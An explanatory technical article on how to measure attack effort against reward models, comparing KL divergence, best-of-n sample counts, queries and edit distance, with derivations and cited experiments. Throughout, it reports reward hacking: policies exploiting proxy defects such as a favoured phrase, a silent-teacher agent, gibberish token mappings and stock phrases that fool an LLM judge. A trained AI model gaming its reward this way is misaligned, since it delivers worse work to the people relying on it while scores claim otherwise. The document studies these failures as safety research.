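# Measuring attack effort against reward models: KL divergence, samples, training steps, queries and edit distance

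## What a budget measures when a reward model is attacked

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns one number, a score that stands in for human judgment of the response. Companies that build chatbots rely on reward models because human judgment is slow and expensive. People compare a limited set of responses, the network learns to predict their choices, and it can then score any number of other responses. Developers mainly use the scores to train a language model to write higher-scoring responses, or to pick the highest-scoring of several responses that a language model has written.

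Both uses involve searching for responses with high scores, and some of those scores are wrong. A light search mostly finds good responses, while a heavy one also finds responses that the reward model scores far too high. Whether a reward model is robust therefore depends on how hard somebody searched, and researchers report that effort in units that have no obvious way to convert between them: KL divergence (a measure of how far a model's behavior has drifted from its starting point), samples drawn, training steps, queries to the reward model, and words changed. "Attack" here means any search for high-scoring responses, including ordinary training, whether or not anyone intends harm.

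### Proxy reward and gold reward

Training a reward model starts from pairs. Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, describe the usual recipe: crowdworkers see two responses to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer, and gradient descent adjusts the network until its scores fit those choices. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the standard link between scores and choices, the probability that a person prefers response A to response B is

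$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

where $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the two scores. A gap of 1 predicts that the person picks A 73% of the time, and a gap of 2 predicts 88%. Only gaps matter, so adding 10 to every score changes no prediction. A score has no natural zero, and a 3 from one reward model need not mean what a 3 from another means.

The policy is the language model being optimized, treated as a probability distribution over possible responses to a prompt. The reference policy is that model before it is optimized against the reward model. Training usually rewards high scores and penalizes moving away from the reference policy, because the reward model was trained on a limited range of responses and its scores are less reliable on unfamiliar ones.

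The proxy reward is the score that the search increases. The gold reward is whatever counts as the truth, ideally human judgment. Because human labels are expensive, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) uses a larger reward model in place of humans, and many later experiments do the same. Overoptimization is the regime in which proxy reward keeps rising while gold reward stalls or falls. It is a case of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one once people make it a target. Lambert's textbook chapter *Over Optimization* distinguishes it from overfitting. An overfitted model fails on new examples of the same task, whereas an overoptimized model does get better at earning the proxy reward, which only approximates the goal.

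The damage from optimizing against a decent proxy depends on where the proxy's errors are and whether the search reaches them. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, attributes the damage to compression. A reward model reduces a rich judgment to one number, so different behaviors get the same number, and optimization then finds responses with a high number and low quality. This can't be the whole explanation, since compression alone does no damage. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) gives the simplest counterexample. A proxy equal to the gold reward plus a constant gets every number wrong but ranks every response correctly, so picking the highest-scoring response never hurts.

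Suppose a reward model ranks responses perfectly, except that it gives the same top score to any response containing a certain four-word phrase. The reference policy writes the phrase in one response out of 1,000, and those responses are of average quality. Real defects can be similar. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces a verbal tic in ChatGPT to a reward signal meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality. In 76.2% of the datasets in the company's audit, that signal tended to score responses mentioning goblins or gremlins above other responses to the same problem.

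### Four ways of applying pressure

**Selecting among samples.** In best-of-n, the reference policy writes n responses and the reward model picks the winner, leaving the policy unchanged. With 10 draws, the chance that the phrase appears at all is about 1%, so selection usually returns a good response. With 1,000 draws the chance is 63%, and whenever the phrase appears, it wins. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) gives the general rule that a defect confined to a small top fraction of the scores stays practically invisible until n is about one divided by that fraction. It also points out that at n = 64, about half of the winners come from the top 1% of scores, a region that barely affects the averages benchmarks use to grade reward models.

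**Training a policy.** Reinforcement learning updates the policy's weights from batches of scored responses, making whatever scored well more likely. A batch of 64 responses has a 94% chance of not containing the phrase, so the first updates mostly teach real improvements. When a response with the phrase does appear, it outscores the others, and the update makes the phrase slightly more common. Later batches then contain it more often, which reinforces it further. *Discretizing Reward Models* (2026) shows the same order of events in practice. It built reward models from preference data that mixed instruction-following with a spurious preference for hedging, and the policies trained on them first got better at the task, then got worse as training continued. Training can also spread a habit to contexts where it wasn't rewarded. OpenAI applied the Nerdy reward only under the Nerdy personality,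 yet creature words rose by nearly the same relative proportion in samples without that personality.

**Searching over tokens with gradients.** Someone who has the reward model's weights can compute which token swaps (a token is a word or a piece of one) should raise the score, try the promising ones, and repeat. This search can find a phrase even if the reference policy hasn't written it. It may also find strings that no language model would write. Christian and colleagues adapted a gradient method to search for high-scoring answers, and many of the results were ungrammatical. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) ran a search of this kind against process reward models, which score a solution step by step. They also sort attacks by the access each one needs. Gradient search needs the weights, policy training needs only the scores, and a ready-made set of edits needs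 neither.

**Editing a given text.** The attacker starts from an existing response and changes a little of it. In the example, four inserted words lift a bad answer to the top score. Older methods from text classification swap in synonyms or alter the style. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) tried two of these methods on a reward model and found them weak. On held-out prompts, the synonym method fooled the reward model 18.8% of the time by a loose criterion and never by a strict one. The loose criterion requires only that the proxy prefer the altered response while the gold reward prefers the original. The strict one requires an above-average proxy score and a gold score far below average. An attack policy they trained with reinforcement learning succeeded every time by both criteria.

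### Budgets, units and robustness curves

A budget is the limit on how much optimization an attack may apply, and the budget unit is the quantity in which someone states that limit. Wahi lists sample count, training resources, context length and permitted edits as possible budgets. A robustness curve plots gold reward, or the share of attacks that succeed, against the budget. The one-phrase example gives a curve that anyone can check. Suppose gold reward across the reference policy's responses follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1:

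| Responses drawn (n) | Chance that the phrase turns up | Average gold reward of the winner |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0 |
| 10 | 1% | 1.52 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 2.27 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 1.19 |
| 5,000 | 99.3% | 0.02 |

Without the defect, 1,000 draws would have given 3.24. A tester who stopped at 100 would report a healthy reward model, which would be correct for budgets up to 100. Not every curve has this shape. In Wahi's toy case with five possible outputs, the base policy earns a true reward of 0.31. When the proxy overrates rare, poor outputs, selection first raises the true reward to 0.68 and then lowers it toward 0.10. When the proxy instead overrates the most common output, the true reward falls from the start.

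The units for the horizontal axis fall into three kinds.

Some budgets measure how far the distribution of responses has moved from the reference policy, usually by KL divergence. Gao and colleagues treat KL divergence as a resource that gets used up, and *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) calls the limit on it an information budget. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) saw KL divergence surge when their policy collapsed during training against a language model acting as judge. The policy's answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens of stock opening phrases, which the judge kept accepting.

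Other budgets measure the attacker's work in samples, training steps, queries or computing time. For one-token answers, an attacker can try every possibility. Christian and colleagues scored every token in a reward model's vocabulary as a reply to a question, which took about 128,000 queries for models built on Llama 3 and 256,000 for those built on Gemma. Work is easy to undercount. Bukharin and colleagues gave the text-editing methods 50 attempts per prompt and their trained attacker 4, which makes the trained attacker look more efficient as well as stronger, but the 4 attempts don't include the reinforcement learning used to train it.

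The remaining kind of budget measures how much a text has changed. The standard measure is edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into another. Wahi similarly distinguishes limits on a prompt's text from limits on behavior, and warns against using one in place of the other, because a one-line instruction can change a model's behavior a great deal and a long addition may barely affect it.

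The budget needed to exploit the same defect in the same reward model differs by measure. Exploiting the phrase takes about 1,000 samples by selection or four insertions by editing. A policy that always writes the phrase and otherwise behaves like the reference policy has a KL divergence of 6.9 nats (natural-log units) from the reference policy.

### What to ask of a unit

No unit is best for every purpose, but a good one should meet five requirements. The sections on individual units test each unit against these requirements.

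1. It rises with pressure. More of the unit should mean a harder search for high scores. KL divergence can fail here, because a policy can drift in directions that have nothing to do with the reward. In a three-output example of Wahi's, one family of policies moves up to 0.280 nats from the base and the other only 0.013, and yet the one that stays close contains the worse overestimate by the proxy (0.4 against 0.33), because it moves toward the output that the proxy overrates.

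2. Somebody can measure it. Counting samples is trivial. KL divergence requires the probabilities that both policies assign to a response, and a gradient search produces a single text instead of a policy, so someone must first decide what its KL divergence would even mean.

3. It means the same across attack methods. Gao and colleagues concluded that KL divergence should not serve to compare different optimization methods, after finding that reinforcement learning uses up far more of it than best-of-n does. They suggest the proxy reward itself as another yardstick, on which the two methods look more alike.

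4. It means the same across reward models. The proxy reward runs into trouble here, since each reward model has its own scale and researchers must recenter and rescale the scores before comparing them. A sample count does not have this problem: as Gui and colleagues note, best-of-n depends only on the order of the scores, so stretching the scale changes nothing. A fixed set of attack texts is a poor unit for a different reason. Christian and colleagues had ten reward models rank the same list of people, things and concepts, and the average rank correlation between two models was only 0.55, so texts that hit one model's weak spot may miss another's.

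5. It matches the way people will use the reward model. If a product keeps the best of 16 responses, the curve up to n = 16 is the one that matters, and a long training run against the same reward model needs a different test. Here the evidence is milder than the phrase example might suggest. Gui and colleagues examined public pools of 32 responses per prompt, across five tasks and several reward models, and found few cases where drawing more responses made the result worse, all of them in code generation. That is reassuring for products that draw 32 responses or fewer. It settles little about rarer defects, because a pool of 32 would contain the one-in-1,000 phrase only about 3% of the time.

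## KL divergence from the reference policy

For a prompt $x$ and a response $y$, write $\pi_0(y \mid x)$ for the response's probability under the reference policy and $\pi(y \mid x)$ for its probability under the optimized policy. KL divergence is the average log-ratio of the two, taken over the responses that the optimized policy writes:

$$K = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}\right]$$

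K is zero when the two policies assign the same probability to every response, and it has no upper limit. For the policy that always writes the four-word phrase, every log-ratio is the natural logarithm of 1,000, which gives the 6.9 nats stated earlier.

The order of the two policies matters because KL divergence averages only over responses from the first. The usual order, called reverse KL, puts the policy being measured first. It can stay finite even if that policy abandons nearly everything the reference policy writes, and becomes infinite only if the policy writes something the reference policy never would. That suits tests of reward models, where the concern is unfamiliar responses. With the order swapped, the phrase policy's KL divergence is infinite, since the reference policy mostly writes responses that the phrase policy never does. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) give a practical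 reason for the usual order in *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF*. The other order needs samples from the reference policy, but training produces samples from the current one. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual name for training against a reward model.)

Developers rarely hold KL divergence to a stated limit. More often they subtract a multiple of it from the reward, so the final KL divergence is an outcome of the run. Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), reports that most implementations did this as of 2026. Lambert's *Lecture 10* describes an older scheme that is closer to a budget. The first team to train language models this way picked a target KL divergence and kept adjusting the penalty to hold the run there, so that runs with different random seeds were comparable. Recent recipes for training agents, including those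 for GLM-5 and Kimi K3, have dropped the penalty, but anyone who keeps a copy of the starting model can still compute the KL divergence afterwards.

### Estimating it from samples

The sum over all possible responses is too large to compute, so a tester samples responses from the optimized policy, computes the log-probability of each one under both models, and averages the differences. The KL divergence is never negative, but the difference for a single response can be.

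Liu and colleagues compare three quantities that people average over sampled responses to estimate the KL divergence. With $\delta = \pi_0(y)/\pi(y)$, the plain log-ratio, $k_1 = -\log\delta$, is correct on average but noisy. The second, $k_2 = \tfrac12(\log\delta)^2$, is less noisy but biased. The third, $k_3 = \delta - 1 - \log\delta$, is popular because the added $\delta - 1$ averages to zero, provided that the optimized policy can still produce every response the reference policy can. Otherwise the estimate is wrong. For the phrase policy, $k_1$ gives the correct 6.9 nats, $k_2$ gives 23.9 and $k_3$ gives 5.9. Every sampled response yields the same value, so the sample would not reveal the error.

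Liu and colleagues also prove that minimizing $k_1$ directly as a training loss does not push the policy toward the reference policy, so a KL term in a training script doesn't guarantee that KL divergence stayed small.

Estimates of K can also be too low when the optimized policy rarely writes the exploit. Suppose the reference policy writes an exploit once in a billion responses and the optimized policy writes it once in 100. K is then 0.15 nats, all from the exploit. A tester who samples 100 responses has a 37% chance of seeing no exploits, and would then estimate K at slightly below zero. Practitioners may also clip extreme values before averaging. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) counts the error from clipping separately from the error from using a finite number of prompts and responses.

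### Tokens, responses and prompts

A language model writes one token at a time, so the probability of a response is the product of its tokens' probabilities, and the log of a product is a sum. This gives the chain rule:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\sum_{t} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\|\, \pi_0(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big)\right]$$

Here $y_{<t}$ is the text before token $t$. The KL divergence of the response is the sum of the per-token KL divergences, averaged over responses sampled from the optimized policy.

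Some researchers report the KL divergence summed over the response, and others divide that sum by the number of tokens. This choice can change which policy ranks as further from the reference. For example, a policy that shifts by 0.1 nats per token over 50-token answers has moved 5 nats per response, while one that shifts by 0.02 nats per token over 1,000-token answers has moved 20. The first policy has moved five times as far per token but only a quarter as far per response.

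Total KL divergence is the better measure of pressure on a reward model, because the reward model scores whole responses. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) trained an agent to play a teacher in a chat, with a reward for how positive the student's replies sounded. An ordinary language model, Mixtral, wrote the student's lines and also served as the reference policy. When the total KL divergence for a 256-token transcript was limited to 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counts as neutral and earns half the maximum reward, so a transcript full of short silences earns a high reward. The agent used most of the 20 nats in the first few turns to break away from normal conversation. After that, silence was the predictable continuation and added almost no KL divergence.

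Lengthening the chat while keeping the limit on total KL divergence fixed lowered the divergence per token, but the share of empty replies stayed about the same at 10 nats and rose at 20. Longer responses therefore give a policy more room to benefit from a shift that adds to the KL divergence only once.

Published KL divergences are usually averaged over prompts as well. If a policy always writes the phrase on 1% of prompts and is otherwise unchanged, its KL divergence is 6.9 nats on those prompts but 0.069 on average. A limit on the average allows this concentrated change, which a limit on each prompt would prevent. Researchers use both kinds of limit. For agents, Cohen and colleagues use a stricter one, on the maximum KL divergence over everything the environment might send back.

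### The square-root bound on reward gain

KL divergence has one great advantage over the other units: it puts a ceiling on how much any policy can gain. The ceiling needs an assumption about the reward. Let $\mu$ be the average reward under the reference policy. The reward is sub-Gaussian with parameter $\sigma$ if, for every $t > 0$,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}\left[e^{t(r-\mu)}\right] \le e^{t^2\sigma^2/2}$$

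This means roughly that high rewards are no more common than under a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$. A bounded reward always meets this condition with $\sigma$ equal to half its range, though the reward's actual standard deviation may be much smaller.

The other ingredient is the entropy inequality, which holds for any function $f$ of the response:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[f] \le K + \log \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}\left[e^{f}\right]$$

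To see why, rewrite the average of $e^f$ under the reference policy as an average of $e^{f - \log(\pi/\pi_0)}$ under the optimized one, and use the fact that the log of an average is at least the average of the logs. Now choose $f = t(r-\mu)$ and write $\Delta$ for the gain in average reward. The sub-Gaussian assumption limits the last term to $t^2\sigma^2/2$, and dividing by $t$ gives

$$\Delta \le \frac{K}{t} + \frac{t\sigma^2}{2}$$

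This is true for every positive $t$, so the best choice is the one that makes the right side smallest. That is $t = \sqrt{2K}/\sigma$, where both terms equal $\sigma\sqrt{K/2}$, and so

$$\Delta \le \sigma\sqrt{2K}$$

If rewards are normally distributed, best-of-n comes close to the bound. Keeping the best of 1,000 responses corresponds to K = 5.91 nats, for which the bound is 3.44σ. The expected best of 1,000 draws is 3.24σ above the mean, or 94% of the bound. Exponential tilting, which multiplies each response's probability by $e^{\beta r}$ for some constant $\beta$ and rescales, reaches the bound exactly in this case. It raises the mean reward without changing the shape of the distribution, and raising the mean by $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$ gives a KL divergence of exactly K nats.

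The ceiling grows with the square root of the KL divergence, so doubling the ceiling takes four times the divergence, and the ceiling rises fastest over the first fraction of a nat. An average over prompts can hide large gains on a few of them. A divergence of 0.069 nats on every prompt allows a gain of 0.37σ, while 6.9 nats on 1% of prompts and none on the rest gives the same average but allows a gain of 3.7σ on that 1%.

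The argument works for both the proxy reward and the gold reward, each with its own σ. If low gold rewards are also no more common than under a bell curve, applying the argument to the negative of the gold reward shows that gold reward can't fall more than $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$ below the reference policy's average. At 20 nats that bound is 6.3σ, which rules out very little.

### How the budget depends on the reward model's training data

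The square-root bound does not depend on how good the reward model is. In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) find that the gain a reward model can deliver after learning from only M comparisons scales as the square root of the smaller of K and log M.

In their model, every possible response has a gold reward drawn independently from a bell curve. Each prompt makes a random fraction $p$ of all responses relevant, and the data consist of M pairs, each labeled with the better response. The base policy knows nothing about rewards. Any policy that uses the data within a budget K then satisfies

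$$\Delta \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

The K half is the bound derived above. The log M half comes from counting the responses in the data. M pairs contain at most 2M different responses, of which about 2pM are relevant to the given prompt. The data contain no information about any other response, so the policy can do no better than pick the best of those 2pM. The best of N draws from a normal distribution is at most about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log N}$ above average.

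To show that the bound is nearly attainable, Aouad and colleagues construct a dataset that compares every pair among about $\sqrt{2M}$ responses, which yields a full ranking. A policy that draws a random subset of about $e^K$ relevant responses and keeps the highest-ranked one comes within a factor of roughly $\sqrt2$ of the bound. The same scaling holds with noisy labels, but with a smaller constant.

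Their experiments used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold reward, with proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. The training data had 300 comparisons for each of 1,000 prompts from a public chat dataset, and the researchers varied the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000 by adding prompts. They evaluated each proxy on 128 other prompts, with 8,192 responses per prompt, and recorded the highest gold reward that best-of-n reached for any n up to 8,192.

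For the smallest proxy, a curve of the form $a + b\sqrt{\log M}$ fitted the ten peaks with an R² (the share of variation explained) of 0.992, compared with 0.803 for growth proportional to $\sqrt M$ and 0.571 for growth proportional to M. This is strong evidence that reward gains rise very slowly with data, but the square root is less certain. Plain log M fitted the smallest proxy almost as well, at 0.990, and slightly better than the square root when the labels were noisy. For the two larger proxies, trained on clean labels, the square root fitted better by a statistically significant margin.

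Exponential tilting gave nearly the same results as best-of-n, with an R² of 0.991 for the smallest proxy. Aouad and colleagues applied it by reweighting the 8,192 sampled responses, so it stands in for an ideal form of reinforcement learning. They left tests with policy training to future work.

The budget K should therefore grow like log(pM), since a smaller budget leaves gains unused and a larger one adds nothing. The value of $p$ is unknown for real datasets, but it cancels out of comparisons. If pM is large, 100 times as much data raises the useful budget by log 100, or 4.6 nats, whatever $p$ is. For example, if one reward model's data support 6 nats, another's with 100 times as many comparisons would support 10.6. Testing both at 10 nats would push the first well past its limit and keep the second within its own, so the result would depend more on the size of the datasets than on the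 design of the reward models. That is fine for a developer choosing which of the two to deploy, but a researcher comparing training methods should give both the same M, or compare them at budgets that differ by the log of the ratio of their dataset sizes.

The advice about K calls for some caution because it comes from the theory, while the experiments test how high the peak is, not which K produces it. The theory assumes an ideal proxy that makes the best possible use of the data. With such a proxy, raising K beyond log(pM) brings no benefit but does not lower gold reward. The fall in gold reward that Gao and colleagues observed therefore requires a proxy with a kind of error that the theory leaves out. M also varied together with training time, because the proxies saw each comparison once, in batches of 600. Training on the smallest dataset took a single update of the network, and training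 on the largest took 500.

### Hard cases

The chain rule separates the useless drift that Gao and colleagues warn about from useful movement. It splits K into two terms: the KL divergence between the two policies' distributions of proxy scores, and the average KL divergence between their distributions over responses with the same score. Only the first term can raise the proxy reward. If a policy starts opening every answer with a greeting that the reference policy uses in 5% of answers, and the greeting doesn't affect the score, this adds log 20, or about 3 nats, all in the second term. Best-of-n and exponential tilting select by score alone, so their second term is zero. Training changes the whole network and can increase both terms, which may be part of why reinforcement learning uses so much more KL divergence than best-of-n.

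**Large exploits at small KL divergence.** The silent teacher is an example. Silence is unusual in a conversation, but it is a simple pattern, and Cohen and colleagues argue that simple patterns generally add little KL divergence. A good predictor trained on human text must assign some probability to the writer doing something simple and strange in a new situation, and an optimizer can exploit that. For an idealized predictor, they prove that the KL divergence needed to switch to a nearly reward-maximizing policy is limited by roughly the length of the shortest program that describes the switch. More training data hardly helps. The idealized predictor isn't computable, so the theorem applies to real models only by analogy.

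The experiment supports part of the analogy. A budget of 10 nats allows a policy to always do something the reference policy does once in 22,000 times. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real teachers would keep answering a student with silence. If they are right, the agent was within 10 nats of the language model but more than 10 nats from the people whose writing the model imitates. GPT-3.5-turbo chose the untrained model's transcripts over the 20-nat agent's in 89% of comparisons.

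**Heavy-tailed errors.** The square-root bound fails if extreme rewards are too common. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, call a distribution heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding $t$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential. The average of $e^{tr}$ is then infinite for every positive $t$, so the entropy inequality gives no limit on the average reward. They prove that for a heavy-tailed reward, a policy can have an arbitrarily high average reward with a KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero.

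The construction moves a little probability to very high rewards. Suppose the chance that a response from the reference policy scores above $t$ is $1/t^3$. Scores above 1,000 then occur once in a billion responses. A policy that produces them 1% of the time raises the average score by more than 10, with a KL divergence of 0.15 nats. Scores above a million are far rarer, but producing them once in 100,000 responses also raises the average by more than 10, and the KL divergence falls to 0.0003 nats. If the scores instead follow a bell curve with standard deviation 1, raising the average by 10 requires at least 50 nats.

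If the proxy reward is the true reward plus a heavy-tailed error, such a policy earns a very high proxy reward but essentially the same true reward as the reference policy. "Catastrophic" is a strong word for this, since the theorem describes optimization that fails to improve the policy rather than making it worse. The theorem shows only that such policies exist, and Kwa and colleagues say that whether training finds them depends on the training dynamics.

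Kwa and colleagues tested whether two real reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, are heavy-tailed. Scores on text written by a chat model looked normally distributed, and scores on random tokens were ambiguous for the larger model. They also used gradient search to find high-scoring strings. The best was 133 tokens of near-nonsense, to which the chat model gave a log-probability of about −1,340, or −10 nats per token. A policy that output this string 1% of the time and otherwise matched the chat model would raise its average reward by about 0.02, at a KL divergence of 13.35 nats. KL divergence is a good defense against exploits like this one, but Kwa and colleagues don't rule out that stronger searches would find heavier tails.

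Heavy tails aren't necessary for overoptimization either. Gao and colleagues saw gold reward fall with reward models that were probably light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues suggest that those models' errors depended on the true reward, so responses with large errors tended to be bad.

*Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (2026) describes an attack in which a policy writes ordinary text and a fixed mapping turns its tokens into other tokens before the reward model reads them. If the reference is the starting policy with the mapping attached, the KL divergence is zero nats before training begins, because relabeling both distributions in the same way can't increase it. If the reference is a normal language model writing directly in the reward model's vocabulary, the mapped text is gibberish. At the 10 nats per token that Kwa and colleagues found for their string, 100 tokens would come to around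 1,000 nats. The first number measures how much training changed the policy, and the second measures how unlikely the text is under a normal language model. Both are valid, so a KL budget is ambiguous without a stated reference.

A KL divergence from one reference policy can't be converted into a KL divergence from another, because KL divergence doesn't obey the triangle inequality. Cohen and colleagues give an example with two possible actions, in which a trusted policy never takes the bad action and an imitation of it takes that action 0.5% of the time. The trusted policy is 0.005 nats from the imitation. A policy identical to the imitation is zero nats from it but infinitely far from the trusted policy. Some training methods periodically replace the reference with the current policy, as Liu and colleagues note one recent method does. The KL divergence these methods report can stay small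 at every stage while the policy ends up far from where it started.

### Chi-squared divergence and the largest probability ratio

KL divergence averages the logarithm of the probability ratio, so a response that the policy has made a million times as common adds only twice as much to the average as one it has made a thousand times as common. Chi-squared divergence averages the ratio itself and subtracts 1. The largest ratio for any response is a stricter measure. The table applies all three measures to changes already described.

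| Change in the policy | KL (nats) | Chi-squared | Largest ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless greeting, from 5% of responses to all | 3.0 | 19 | 20 |
| Four-word phrase, from 0.1% to 1% | 0.014 | 0.08 | 10 |
| Four-word phrase, from 0.1% to all | 6.9 | 999 | 1,000 |
| Exploit, from one in a billion to 1% | 0.15 | 100,000 | 10 million |

The last change is a twentieth of the size of the harmless greeting by KL divergence, but thousands of times larger by the other two measures. None of the three shows that the greeting is harmless.

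Chi-squared divergence repairs the heavy-tail problem for any reward with a finite variance. The gain is at most $\sigma\sqrt{\chi^2}$, where $\sigma$ is now simply the standard deviation under the reference policy. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, turn this into a guarantee about the true reward. Scale both rewards to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the reference policy, let $\rho$ be the correlation between them there, and let $g$ be the gain in proxy reward. Then

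$$\text{true gain} \ge \frac{1}{\rho}\left(g - \sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

The proof splits the proxy into $\rho$ times the true reward and a leftover that is uncorrelated with it. The leftover has standard deviation $\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$, so a policy can raise the proxy by at most $\sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\chi^2}$ by exploiting it. Any proxy gain beyond that must come from the true reward.

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, consider this guarantee weak and compute the exact worst-case true gain over all true rewards with correlation $\rho$, which is $\rho g - \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\sqrt{\chi^2 - g^2}$. With a correlation of 0.8, a proxy gain of 1 and a chi-squared divergence of 1.25, the earlier formula guarantees a true gain of 0.41 and the exact one guarantees 0.50. But both formulas cross zero at the same point, so they agree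 on when a policy is certain to be no worse than the reference policy. Both need a value for $\rho$, and estimating it requires gold scores for a sample of the reference policy's responses.

In practice, replacing the KL penalty with a chi-squared penalty has made only a modest difference for chatbots. Laidlaw and colleagues trained language models against a small reward model and scored them with a larger one. With the best penalty strength, the median score over five runs was 16.94 for the chi-squared penalty and 16.81 for the KL penalty. That gap is smaller than the standard deviation of the KL runs, which was 0.27. Using either penalty mattered far more than choosing between them, since training with no penalty ended at 9.16. The reference policy scored 16.37.

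The gap may be larger when rewards have heavy tails. The measures in the table correspond to different orders of Rényi divergence: order 1 is KL divergence, order 2 is $\log(1+\chi^2)$, and infinite order is the log of the largest ratio. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* proves that limiting the divergence of any order above 1 caps the gain for a broad class of heavy-tailed rewards. Its experiments raised the proxy's scores to the 6th, 8th or 10th power, keeping their signs. This makes extreme scores far more extreme but leaves the ranking of responses unchanged, so it would not affect best-of-n. Gold reward then rose and collapsed under a KL penalty, but rose and leveled off under penalties of orders 2 to 10. However, the penalty's coefficient was the same for every order, and Rényi divergence never decreases as the order rises, so the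 higher orders also meant a heavier penalty, which could explain part of the improvement.

A limit on the largest ratio gives the simplest guarantee. If no response becomes more than C times as likely, then no kind of response does, so an outcome that the reference policy produces once in a million times happens at most C times in a million, no matter how badly the reward model misjudges it. Best-of-n always meets such a limit, because n draws can't make any response more than n times as likely. For a trained policy, the largest ratio is very hard to establish. A tester can measure the ratios only of sampled responses, and an unseen response can have a higher ratio than all of them, so the tester can report only a lower bound on the largest ratio.

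## Number of samples drawn

Best-of-n is the simplest attack whose budget is measured in samples. It draws n independent responses to a prompt from the reference policy and returns the one with the highest proxy reward, breaking ties at random. The weights never change, so the "optimized policy" is the whole procedure. As Wahi points out, it can return only responses sampled from the reference policy.

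The number of samples, n, is an easy budget to state because it is a whole number that the tester picks before the attack starts. The tester needs only texts and scores, not access to weights or probabilities. Each prompt takes n generations and n scorings. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* reports that even keeping the best of 4 answers gave a significant boost to human preference for WebGPT, a system that answers questions by browsing the web, and that the best of 64 beat a version trained with reinforcement learning.

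### From n to KL divergence

Let $u$ be the percentile of a response's score among everything the reference policy writes, so that a response with $u = 0.99$ outscores 99% of the others. If no two responses share a score, the percentile of a single draw is uniform between 0 and 1. The winner's percentile is below $u$ only if all n draws are below $u$, which has probability $u^n$. The winner's density is the derivative, $n u^{n-1}$. (In terms of the score's own density $f$ and cumulative distribution $F$, it is $n f F^{n-1}$.)

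Since the reference policy's density is 1 at every percentile, $n u^{n-1}$ is also the probability ratio between the two policies. KL divergence averages the log of that ratio over the winners:

$$K = \int_0^1 n u^{n-1} \log\left(n u^{n-1}\right) du = \log n + (n-1)\int_0^1 n u^{n-1}\log u \, du = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

The last step substitutes $-1/n$ for the remaining integral. Sampling only from the top 1/n of responses would give a KL divergence of $\log n$. The divergence for best-of-n is almost one nat lower because about 37% of the responses it selects fall outside the top 1/n.

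In best-of-n sampling, KL divergence grows slowly, by about 0.7 nats each time n doubles. Reaching 10 nats takes about 60,000 samples per prompt, which is why OpenAI considers best-of-n suitable only for small amounts of optimization.

### Ties and repeated answers

The formula assumes that every draw has a different score. Many researchers, including Gao and colleagues, treated it as exact. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that it is an upper bound, and that the true KL divergence can be far lower. The table compares the formula with the exact value for their example of a question with two equally likely answers, and for the reward model with the four-word phrase, where one response in 1,000 shares the top score.

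| Responses drawn (n) | Formula (nats) | Two equally likely answers | Four-word phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.46 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 0.69 | 1.84 |
| 64 | 3.17 | 0.69 | 3.17 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 0.69 | 5.88 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 0.69 | 6.91 |

When there are two equally likely answers, selection can at most return the better one every time, which doubles its probability and gives a KL divergence of log 2. If the reward model favors a phrase that appears in one of every 1,000 responses, the limit is log 1,000, reached when every selected response contains the phrase. Once the number of samples n is large enough to include a top-scoring response every time, drawing more doesn't increase the divergence.

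Beirami and colleagues show that the formula is accurate while $n^2\delta$ is small, where $\delta$ is the probability of the reference policy's most likely response. The error is at most $2n(n-1)\delta$. For long answers, $\delta$ is tiny, so the formula is accurate unless different responses tie. It is loose for short factual answers, such as Gemma 9B's replies to "What is the capital of France?", even at $n$ of about 20. Coarse scores also make it loose, because many responses tie. If a judge grades from 1 to 10 and gives 5% of responses a 10, the KL divergence of best-of-n can never exceed log 20, or about 3 nats.

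Published comparisons that used the formula therefore overstated the KL divergence of best-of-n, so its true trade-off between reward and KL divergence is at least as good as they reported.

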